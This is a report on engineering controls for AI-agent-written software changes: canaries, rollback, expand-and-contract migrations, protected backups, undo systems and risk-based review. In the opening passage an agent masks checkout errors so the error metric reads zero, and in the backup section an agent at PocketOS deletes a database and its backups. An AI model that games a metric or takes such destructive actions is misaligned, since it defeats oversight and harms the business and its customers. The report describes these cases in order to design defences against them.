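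Even with a protected limit, an agent can distort the measurement. Suppose its code catches every checkout error and returns an empty page marked as successful. The error rate falls to zero even though customers can't buy anything. This can happen whether or not the agent was trying to get past the canary. The shop would catch the problem by counting completed orders, or by having a separate program place test orders. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a platform that generates alerts for each service from standard measurements, so they don't depend on what whoever wrote the change remembered to add. Those measurements still come partly from the service's own software, so they also need an outside check.

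The limits can't stay fixed, because new features bring new kinds of fault. When Li and colleagues removed the developers' adjustments for new faults, the share of real faults that Gandalf caught fell by 73.2%. An agent could propose such adjustments, as long as the pipeline tests them and a person approves them. Cloudflare already replays data from past incidents to see how quickly its limits would have reacted. The pipeline could use the same kind of replay to reject any agent-proposed limit that would have let a known outage through.

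## When can an automated rollback undo the damage?

An automated rollback works well when the fault is in the new code, an alarm goes off quickly, and the old version can still handle the data and requests it will receive. It stops the fault from doing more harm but doesn't repair harm already done outside the code, such as deleted records or wrongly charged cards. Removing new code can also increase losses, as it did at the stockbroker Knight Capital.

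### From the alarm to the old version

Suppose the error rate of the shop's new checkout crosses the limit. The rollout software first stops the release so no more machines get the new version. It then sends customers back to the previous version, which takes seconds if machines with that version are still running and minutes if the software has to reinstall it. Then it checks the error rate again. If errors haven't fallen, either the change wasn't the cause or it left something broken behind, and the software should page a person.

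If the fault affects 5% of the shop's 100,000 customers and the rollback ends it after ten minutes, 5,000 customers are affected for a total of 50,000 customer-minutes. If people spend four hours investigating while the new version stays live, the total is 1.2 million, or 24 times as much. Rollback saves this time because, as O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* points out, nobody has to fully understand an outage before rolling back. But it can't save the time before the alarm. If the alarm takes two hours and the rollback five minutes, the harm is still about half that of the four-hour outage.

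The workplace messaging service Slack found in 2023 that its own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, according to Slack's *Deploy Safety*. Customers said interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, so Slack aimed to detect and fix bad deployments automatically within that time. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact from incidents triggered by changes had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, and they fell sharply after Slack introduced automatic rollbacks.

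Measuring from the peak exaggerates the improvement, since a better quarter is likely to follow an unusually bad one anyway. Slack also ran many other projects at the same time, and its figures improved in the programme's first quarter, before Slack deployed any of the planned changes.

### How often engineers use rollback

Most serious incidents end by some means other than a rollback. Satarin (2023), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, summarises a study by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues of 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Engineers ended 22.4% of them with a rollback, which was significantly faster than fixing code or configuration by hand. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that rollbacks ended 15.2% of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, and code fixes ended 7.6%.

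Many of the other incidents had causes that a rollback could not remove, such as failed infrastructure. But code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors caused 52.7% of the Teams incidents. Engineers rolled back in fewer than half of these cases, even assuming that every rollback was for one of them.

In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) examined 30 incidents, ten of which began with a deployment. Rollback helped resolve five incidents, and engineers deployed a fix in seven. One reason for preferring a fix was that a rollback can remove good changes along with the bad one, and another was that it doesn't restore everything a release has altered. In two of the three rollbacks that engineers described in interviews, they also had to delete log files or clear caches (temporary stores of data). In another incident, an engineer correctly suspected a new release but abandoned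 the rollback because bad data left in a cache made the old version look broken too. Automated rollback software could make the same mistake when it checks the service again.

The two Microsoft studies probably understate how often rollback works. They counted rollbacks only in high-severity incidents, and a bad release that software reverses within minutes may never become one. But an automated rollback needs an alarm to start it, and people rather than monitors detected 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services.

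### Does easy recovery make teams less careful?

DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that AI's benefit to team performance was larger where people frequently used the rollback features of their version control system, which stores past versions of the code. Undoing an edit this way is different from automatically restoring an old version in production, and DORA states that relying on rollback does not directly reduce instability. DORA suspects that rollback helps because AI-assisted teams work in larger batches, which are harder to review and so need undoing more often.

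The same report suggests that easy recovery may also increase instability. Teams with better internal platforms (shared tools for building and running software) performed better but had slightly more instability. DORA calls this "a form of risk compensation", in which teams experiment more and accept more minor failures because recovery is fast and easy. The survey didn't test that explanation, and better platforms might also make failures easier to notice.

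DORA considers the extra instability acceptable as long as it doesn't affect product performance. But the same report finds that instability still harms product performance and worsens burnout, and that AI use doesn't weaken these effects.

Risk compensation is most dangerous when some failures do permanent damage. If one failed change in 50 does permanent damage, a team with three failures a month can expect it about once every 17 months. If easy rollback leads the team to tolerate 12 failures a month, it can expect such damage about once every four months, however quickly it recovers from the other failures.

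### What the old code can't restore

| Damage from a bad release | What restoring the old code does | What else the shop must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checkout page crashes | Ends the problem | Usually nothing |
| Customers pay twice | Stops further double charges | Refund the customers |
| The code deletes orders | Stops further deletions | Recover the orders from a backup |
| Customers get a wrong email | Stops further emails | Send a correction |
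| A page reveals a secret key | Stops showing the key | Cancel the key, replace it and look for misuse |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no remedy exists or its cost is prohibitive, and distinguishes such actions from those that a later action can compensate for. A refund can compensate for a double charge, although the customer may already have overdrawn their account. Leaking a home address is irreversible because nothing can make a stranger who has seen it forget it.

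### Changing a database in reversible steps

A rollback can also fail because the old code no longer works with the database. Suppose the shop keeps each delivery address in one column and wants separate columns for street and postcode. An agent could create the new columns, move the data and delete the old column in a single change. If checkout then failed, a rollback would restore code that looks for the deleted column.

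The standard technique, often called expand and contract, spreads the work over several releases:

1. Add the new columns, which the old code ignores.
2. Release code that writes addresses in both forms but still reads the old one.
3. Copy existing addresses into the new columns.
4. Release code that reads the new columns but still writes both forms.
5. Release code that no longer uses the old column, and delete the column some time later.

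At each step, the previous version still works with the database. The old column is also a spare copy in case step 3 garbled some of the postcodes, which is a good reason to keep it for a while.

Agents are well suited to this tedious sequence, but one asked to "split the address field" may still do all the steps at once. The pipeline can prevent that by rejecting any change that deletes a column still used by the running version or by the version a rollback would restore. It can also run the old version's tests against the new database before each release.

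### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

In August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete release, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight was installing code for a new trading programme on eight servers. The new code reused a flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

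A technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, Power Peg started on that server and kept trading long after it had filled them. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, where it was working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. The SEC writes that removing the code worsened the problem, but doesn't estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

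The old version had been harmless in July because no orders carried the flag. By August, incoming orders did carry it, so the old code was no longer harmless. Knight's staff restored it by hand, but automated rollback software could have made the same mistake. The software would have been more likely to detect the problem if it had restored one server first and checked that server's trades before continuing.

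Knight also had no procedure for halting the trading system when it malfunctioned. Switching it off would have stopped the losses without anyone having to identify the faulty version. For software that spends money or deletes data, an automatic stop may therefore be safer than an automatic rollback.

Rollbacks and automated responses have backfired. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi studied, undoing a faulty configuration produced an untested combination of settings that turned out to be incompatible. In another, automatic health checks responded to a partial outage by taking every machine out of service, although the machines were healthy.

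### Backups and delayed deletion

A company needs a copy that the agent can't destroy to recover overwritten data. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the database and its recent backups. A company can avoid this by keeping backups in a separate cloud account that the agent has no credentials for. The backup program should be able to add copies but not alter or delete them until a set period has passed.

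Restoring a backup can also destroy good data. Suppose the shop takes 100 orders an hour, its last backup ran at 2 am, and an agent overwrites every delivery charge at 3 pm. Restoring the whole backup immediately would lose 1,300 orders. Many databases also keep a log of changes, from which engineers can rebuild the data as it stood at 2:59 pm. But if nobody notices the mistake until 6 pm, returning the live database to that point would still lose the 300 orders placed since. A better method is to rebuild the data in a separate copy, then transfer only the correct delivery charges to the live database.

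Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested rollback on small text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its exact starting state but erased the later edits. A procedure that merged the two versions kept the later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a test database, undoing an agent's work by deleting the table it had created could also erase a row added since. A recovery test should therefore check both that the old data comes back and that later work survives.

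Delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 pm on a Friday, Railway's 48-hour delay runs out at 5 pm on Sunday, before most office staff are back at work. A seven-day delay would cover an ordinary weekend but require some extra storage. The company still needs a way for an authorised person to delete data immediately, for example when a file of passwords has become public.

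### Undo systems for agents

Researchers are developing undo systems for the direct actions that a code rollback can't reverse. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. STRATUS, which uses agents to repair failing systems, keeps a stack of the agents' actions. If a repair increases the measured severity of the failure, a separate undo agent reverses those actions. SagaLLM works out compensating actions when it plans the work. If the work fails, it runs them in reverse order, because later actions often depend on earlier ones.

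Few agents can undo damage through automated rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments and deletions.

An undo log can't help with an action that can't be reversed, so some systems check actions before running them. *POLAR*'s method searches for a sequence of steps that would undo an action, and rejects the action if it isn't reversible enough. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The lowest covers actions that only read data, and the highest includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. Their software sends anything in the top three classes to a person for approval.

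The software was tested on records of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained attempts to trick the agent. The harmful action could be identified in 29 of the successful attacks. The software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It caught the 11 extra actions because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data. The test can't show whether a person would have refused approval, and the records came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

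Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about as often as the simpler rule. At that rate, a company that gives its agents 100 tasks a day would have to answer almost 160 requests daily. People approve nearly all such requests, as Claude Code users did.

It is also hard to tell which actions are reversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the classifications, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 kept their original class, while 67 received a higher one, meaning the action was judged harder to undo. The software's records listed a code commit as fully reversible, but one test found that the documented undo step failed to restore a merge that was still in progress. A company should therefore test each undo step on a copy of its system before relying on it.

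### Should an agent control the rollback of its own change?

An agent should be able to request a rollback because it may discover a mistake that the organization's measurements miss. If the pipeline has already tested the rollback, an unnecessary one usually causes little more than a delay. Allowing these requests needn't give the agent any power over production. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), agents can return to an earlier point in a long task, but their rollback tool accepts only a reason and can't change anything directly.

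The agent shouldn't be able to veto a rollback, because it may be wrong about whether one would work, as the agent at Replit was. But Knight's losses show that restoring the old version is sometimes the wrong response. The pipeline can check whether a rollback is safe before the release by testing the old version with the new database and a sample of current requests. If the old version fails, the pipeline should mark the release as unsafe to reverse. An alarm would then stop the rollout, switch off the affected feature and page a person instead of triggering a rollback.

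The pipeline should also carry out the rollback instead of the agent, because an agent with permission to install the previous version can often install any version, including one with a known security hole. After withdrawing a version, the pipeline should not release it again without a person's approval. Otherwise an agent still working on the task could resubmit it within minutes.

Agents can do more of the repair work that follows if something else checks it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design for recovering from failures in which a planning agent can choose from only seven kinds of action. A separate program checks each plan before it runs, and the agent gets up to three attempts to correct a rejected one. For the 2,000 customers who paid for delivery twice, an agent could prepare the refunds, and the payment system could reject any refund above £4 and any second refund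 for the same order.

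## Which controls should apply to which agent changes?

A cap on refunds makes sense for an agent that pays customers, but not for one that corrects a typo on the help page. A company can choose controls for each change by asking whether it can undo the change, including effects outside the code, and how many people the change can reach before anyone notices a fault.

| Can the company undo it? | Reach before anyone notices | Example | Controls that fit |
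| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Few people | New text on a help page | Automated tests and an easy revert; no human approval |
| Yes, at a cost | Many people | A new payment rule for delivery charges | Tests the agent can't edit, review by someone who knows the rule, a canary that tracks income per order, automated rollback, a plan for refunds |
| No | Few people | Deleting a test database | A credential that works only on test systems; no human approval |
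| No | Many people | Deleting customer records | No standing permission to delete, a second person's approval of the exact command, delayed deletion, a backup the agent can't reach |

How many customers a fault affects depends on monitoring as well as on how many customers receive the change. If checkout crashes and an alarm goes off within two minutes, few customers are affected, but a wrong delivery charge that triggers no alarm can affect all of them.

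The platform should decide which row applies, because the agent may be wrong about what it is changing, as it apparently was at PocketOS.

A company can also move a change into a safer row. Delaying a deletion makes it reversible for a few days, and a feature flag limits who gets new code. In *30 to 70 PRs a day*, a talk about the monitoring company Honeycomb, Fong-Jones (2026) recommends putting risky agent-written work behind flags. Honeycomb releases about 70 pull requests a day in 12 to 14 deployments, and has to revert or rework one to three.

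### Sorting changes automatically

When there are hundreds of changes a week, software has to do most of the sorting by risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the hosting company Vercel does this. An AI model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, data, security or infrastructure, and a person must review them. Changes to styling, documentation and features behind a switched-off flag count as low risk, and Vercel's agent can approve them.

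The model failed to label 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as high risk, so Vercel adds two fixed rules. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and certain protected files always need a human reviewer. Fixed rules are cruder, but persuasive wording in a pull request can't change the result.

Some companies use a points score instead. ZURB describes an agent that scores pull requests on six factors, including blast radius and reversibility. It approves those under 24 points and sends those over 64 to a person. If the total is a sum of the factor scores, a short, well-tested change that permanently deletes data might score high on one factor and still be approved. A change that is both irreversible and far-reaching should go to a person whatever its total.

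### What each control contributes

Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week and 50 are faulty. Automated tests stop 60% of the faulty changes, leaving 20. Review stops 30% of those, leaving 14, and a canary stops 80% of those, leaving 2.8 a week that reach every customer. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method.

Removing one control at a time shows how much each one adds. With every control in place, 2.8 faulty changes a week would reach everyone. That would rise to 4 without review, 7 without tests and 14 without the canary. The canary therefore prevents 11.2 full-scale failures a week, tests prevent 4.2 and review prevents 1.2.

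The canary's lead somewhat overstates its value, because the canary depends on the other two controls. Without tests, 35 faulty changes would reach it instead of 14, and each one it caught would hold up the release queue. The faults it catches also affect the customers in the canary group.

Review looks time-consuming by comparison. At 20 minutes each, the 970 changes that remain after the tests take 323 hours to review, or about 270 hours for each fault kept from customers. Reviewing only the riskiest changes takes less time per fault. With a risk score as accurate as the one in Meta's historical test, reviewers could read just the 27.3% of changes that contain 60.8% of the faults, at about 120 hours for each fault kept from customers.

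Reviewers may also review more carefully when they have fewer changes to review. After Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. By then reviewers could also see the model's warning, so the lighter load may not explain the whole increase. Only one change caused an incident during the trial, and a person had approved it even though the model had labelled it high risk.

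### When controls miss the same faults

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if each rate describes the faults that reach that control. Companies more often measure each control separately, on faults of every kind, and then multiply, which overstates safety when the controls tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose 10 of the 50 faults are misread tasks, like the fix that made a second delivery free. Tests stop 30 of the 40 ordinary faults and none of the misread tasks. If review and the canary were each tried on all 50 faults, review would stop 14 ordinary faults and one misread task, and the canary would stop 39 ordinary faults and one misread task. Measured separately, tests still stop 60% of faults, review 30% and the canary 80%.

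Together, the controls now let through about 8.3 faults a week, nearly three times as many as before. Almost all of these (8.1) come from misread tasks. The canary stops only 47% of the faults that reach it, because earlier controls have already caught most of the easy ones.

| Controls in place | Faults reaching everyone, if misses are unrelated | Faults reaching everyone, with the shared blind spot |
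| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| No tests | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| No review | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| No canary | 14.0 | 15.5 |

With the same three rates, anywhere from zero to 10 faults a week could escape, depending on how much the misses overlap. The blind spot also affects which control to add next. A check on delivery income per order that caught half the misread tasks would prevent about four failures a week, while a better crash detector would prevent almost none.

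Teams can easily create shared blind spots by accident, for example by having one model write both the code and its tests, which LeadDev calls the "self-grading loop". *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's review model checks all of the company's internal pull requests. It also reports that the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. Developers reacted positively to over 80% of the model's reviews, but that figure doesn't account for faults that both the model and the developers missed.

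Staged rollout and automated rollback also often miss the same failures, because both depend on the same alarm. If the alarm doesn't measure delivery income, a drop in that income won't stop the rollout or trigger the rollback.

### One command outside the pipeline

If an agent also takes one direct action in the same week, deleting the customer records, none of the three controls stops it. The week's total rises from 2.8 failures to 3.8, which does not look very alarming.

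Counting incidents greatly understates the harm from the deletion. If each faulty change disrupts 100,000 customers for an hour, the 2.8 faults cause 280,000 customer-hours of disruption. If the deletion locks the same customers out for 30 hours, about as long as the crisis at PocketOS, it causes three million. Even one such deletion every ten weeks would do as much harm as all the faulty changes in that time, and some of the records might never be recovered.

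A company in this position would gain more, and probably spend less, by removing the agent's permission to delete than by perfecting all three pipeline controls.

### How Spotify revised its controls

Spotify has more than doubled its monthly merged changes. Its coding agent, Honk, once took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, but by March 2026 it took ten days, according to InfoQ (2026). Review had become the bottleneck, and Spotify responded in part by changing what it expected of reviewers.

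*AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, by Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, reports that most of Spotify's automated maintenance changes merge without human involvement once they pass safety checks. In 2026 an automated upgrade of a software component passed the checks but failed in production and affected users. Spotify is responding by strengthening safeguards, adding rollback capacity, and releasing automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the service.

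The schedule limits a faulty change's reach, because someone who knows the service is awake when the change goes live. Vercel's experience suggests that companies that drop mandatory review need such a rule. Waiting for a colleague's review had kept many of its changes within office hours. After it dropped the requirement, its busiest merging time moved from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points.

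Other failures at Spotify had little to do with who wrote the code. On 24 June, new video episodes took hours to publish instead of the usual minutes. A batch job was competing with them for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased how much each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Spotify fixed the scheduler, gave batch jobs lower priority, added capacity and began monitoring the whole process.

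That monitoring filled a gap. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that customers told Spotify about the delay before its alarms went off, and that the company corrected its published timeline after a complaint.

Singer also warns that small regressions can build up even when each release looks healthy. If 100 releases each slow the app by 0.2%, and the canary detects only slowdowns of 2% or more, all of them pass and the app ends up 22% slower. With agents, a team reaches 100 releases sooner. Comparing the current version with one from several months ago would expose the drift, as would a fixed limit on loading time.

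It is unclear whether the revision has reduced incidents. Gergely experienced three outages between 20 May and 24 June, and blames leadership for being more interested in AI than in reliability. Singer blames the pace of change, not the quality of AI-assisted code. On 24 November, after Spotify had described its new controls, another outage produced more than 14,000 user reports at its peak, according to Business Standard's *Spotify back online after brief outage affects thousands of users in US* (2026). Reports fell sharply within 30 minutes. One outage with a quick recovery is too little evidence to judge whether the controls work.

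### Incidents per change and total harm

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. By 2026 the company was merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests, so at the same rate per pull request, it would have had about 46 incidents a quarter. It had 32 in the first quarter, which looked like an improvement, but 53 in the second.

The second figure is 15% above the old rate per pull request, a gap that chance could easily produce. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with changes. But its customers and engineers faced almost three times as many incidents as in 2024, and the company reports strain on its teams. A steady rate of incidents per change shows that the controls are holding, but people are worse off if total harm rises. Honeycomb has had no spectacular AI-caused failure, which it credits to barriers between components, feature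 flags and minimal permissions, among other controls.

At the customer-service software company Intercom, deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. An AI reviewer approves more than 19% of Intercom's pull requests on its own and refuses large ones, but other changes in the same period may have helped reduce downtime. Most of the company's largest outages had causes other than product code, such as infrastructure faults, so a measure limited to code changes would miss them.

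### Testing a control

The quickest way to test a control is to plant known faults and count how many it catches. If it catches 80 of 100, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The company should take the faults from its past incidents and include some where the agent misread the task, since testing only simple crashes would make every control look more effective than it is. Reviewers shouldn't know which changes contain planted faults, and the pipeline must block those changes from production even after approval.

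Planted faults can also reveal blind spots that the controls share, provided that every fault goes through every control, even after one has caught it. The canary can run on a copy of the system with recorded requests. At the rates assumed above, about six of 100 faults should get past all three controls if the controls miss faults independently. If 17 get past, as they would with the blind spot in the example, the company should look at what those 17 have in common.

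To measure how a rule changes people's behaviour, which planted faults can't show, a company can introduce the rule in some teams before others. Suppose ten teams adopt it in January and ten in April. Between January and March, incidents fall from 20 to 12 in the first group and from 20 to 16 in the second. The rule's estimated effect is then about four fewer incidents, not eight, because incidents also fell by four without it. With numbers this small, even that difference could be luck. The company should choose at random which teams go first, because teams chosen after a bad quarter would probably improve anyway.

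Extra review is easier to test, because the pipeline can assign it at random to individual changes. Vercel ran a trial that came close to this. It first labelled changes by risk without showing engineers the labels, then showed them, and finally let low-risk changes skip review. Vercel decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their normal rate. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of the 513 that were reviewed.

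But engineers chose which changes to send for review and may have picked the ones that worried them. A similar problem affects Intercom's revert rates for backend code, which were 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. Honeycomb points out that people may be left with the harder work. Assigning the work at random would remove this difference in difficulty.

### How many changes a test needs

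A few hundred changes without an incident are too few to rule out a failure rate that would matter at scale. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, a messaging company. When nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, here 0.6%. At that rate, a company that releases 1,000 changes a week would average six incidents a week.

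Comparing incident rates with and without a control takes far more changes. For an 80% chance of detecting that the control has halved a rare incident rate, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about 47 ÷ *p* changes, where *p* is the rate without the control.

| Incident rate without the control | Changes needed in each group | Time for both groups at 1,000 changes a week |
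| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6% | about 2,900 | 6 weeks |
| 0.28% | about 17,000 | 8 months |
| 0.01% | about 470,000 | 18 years |

In each case the company would have to go through about 70 incidents before it had an answer. It would need even more if it assigned the control to whole teams instead of single changes, because changes within a team tend to fail for similar reasons. A planted-fault test doesn't require real incidents. With about 200 planted faults for each version of a control, the company could detect a drop in the miss rate from 20% to 10%.

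A company should test directly whether its permissions stop an agent from deleting customer records, rather than wait for 70 such deletions. It can build a copy of the database, give the agent's credential the same permissions there as in production, and use that credential to try to delete a record. If the deletion succeeds, the company has found the gap without losing real data. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the permissions, and try every other route the agent could use, including the hosting company's API.
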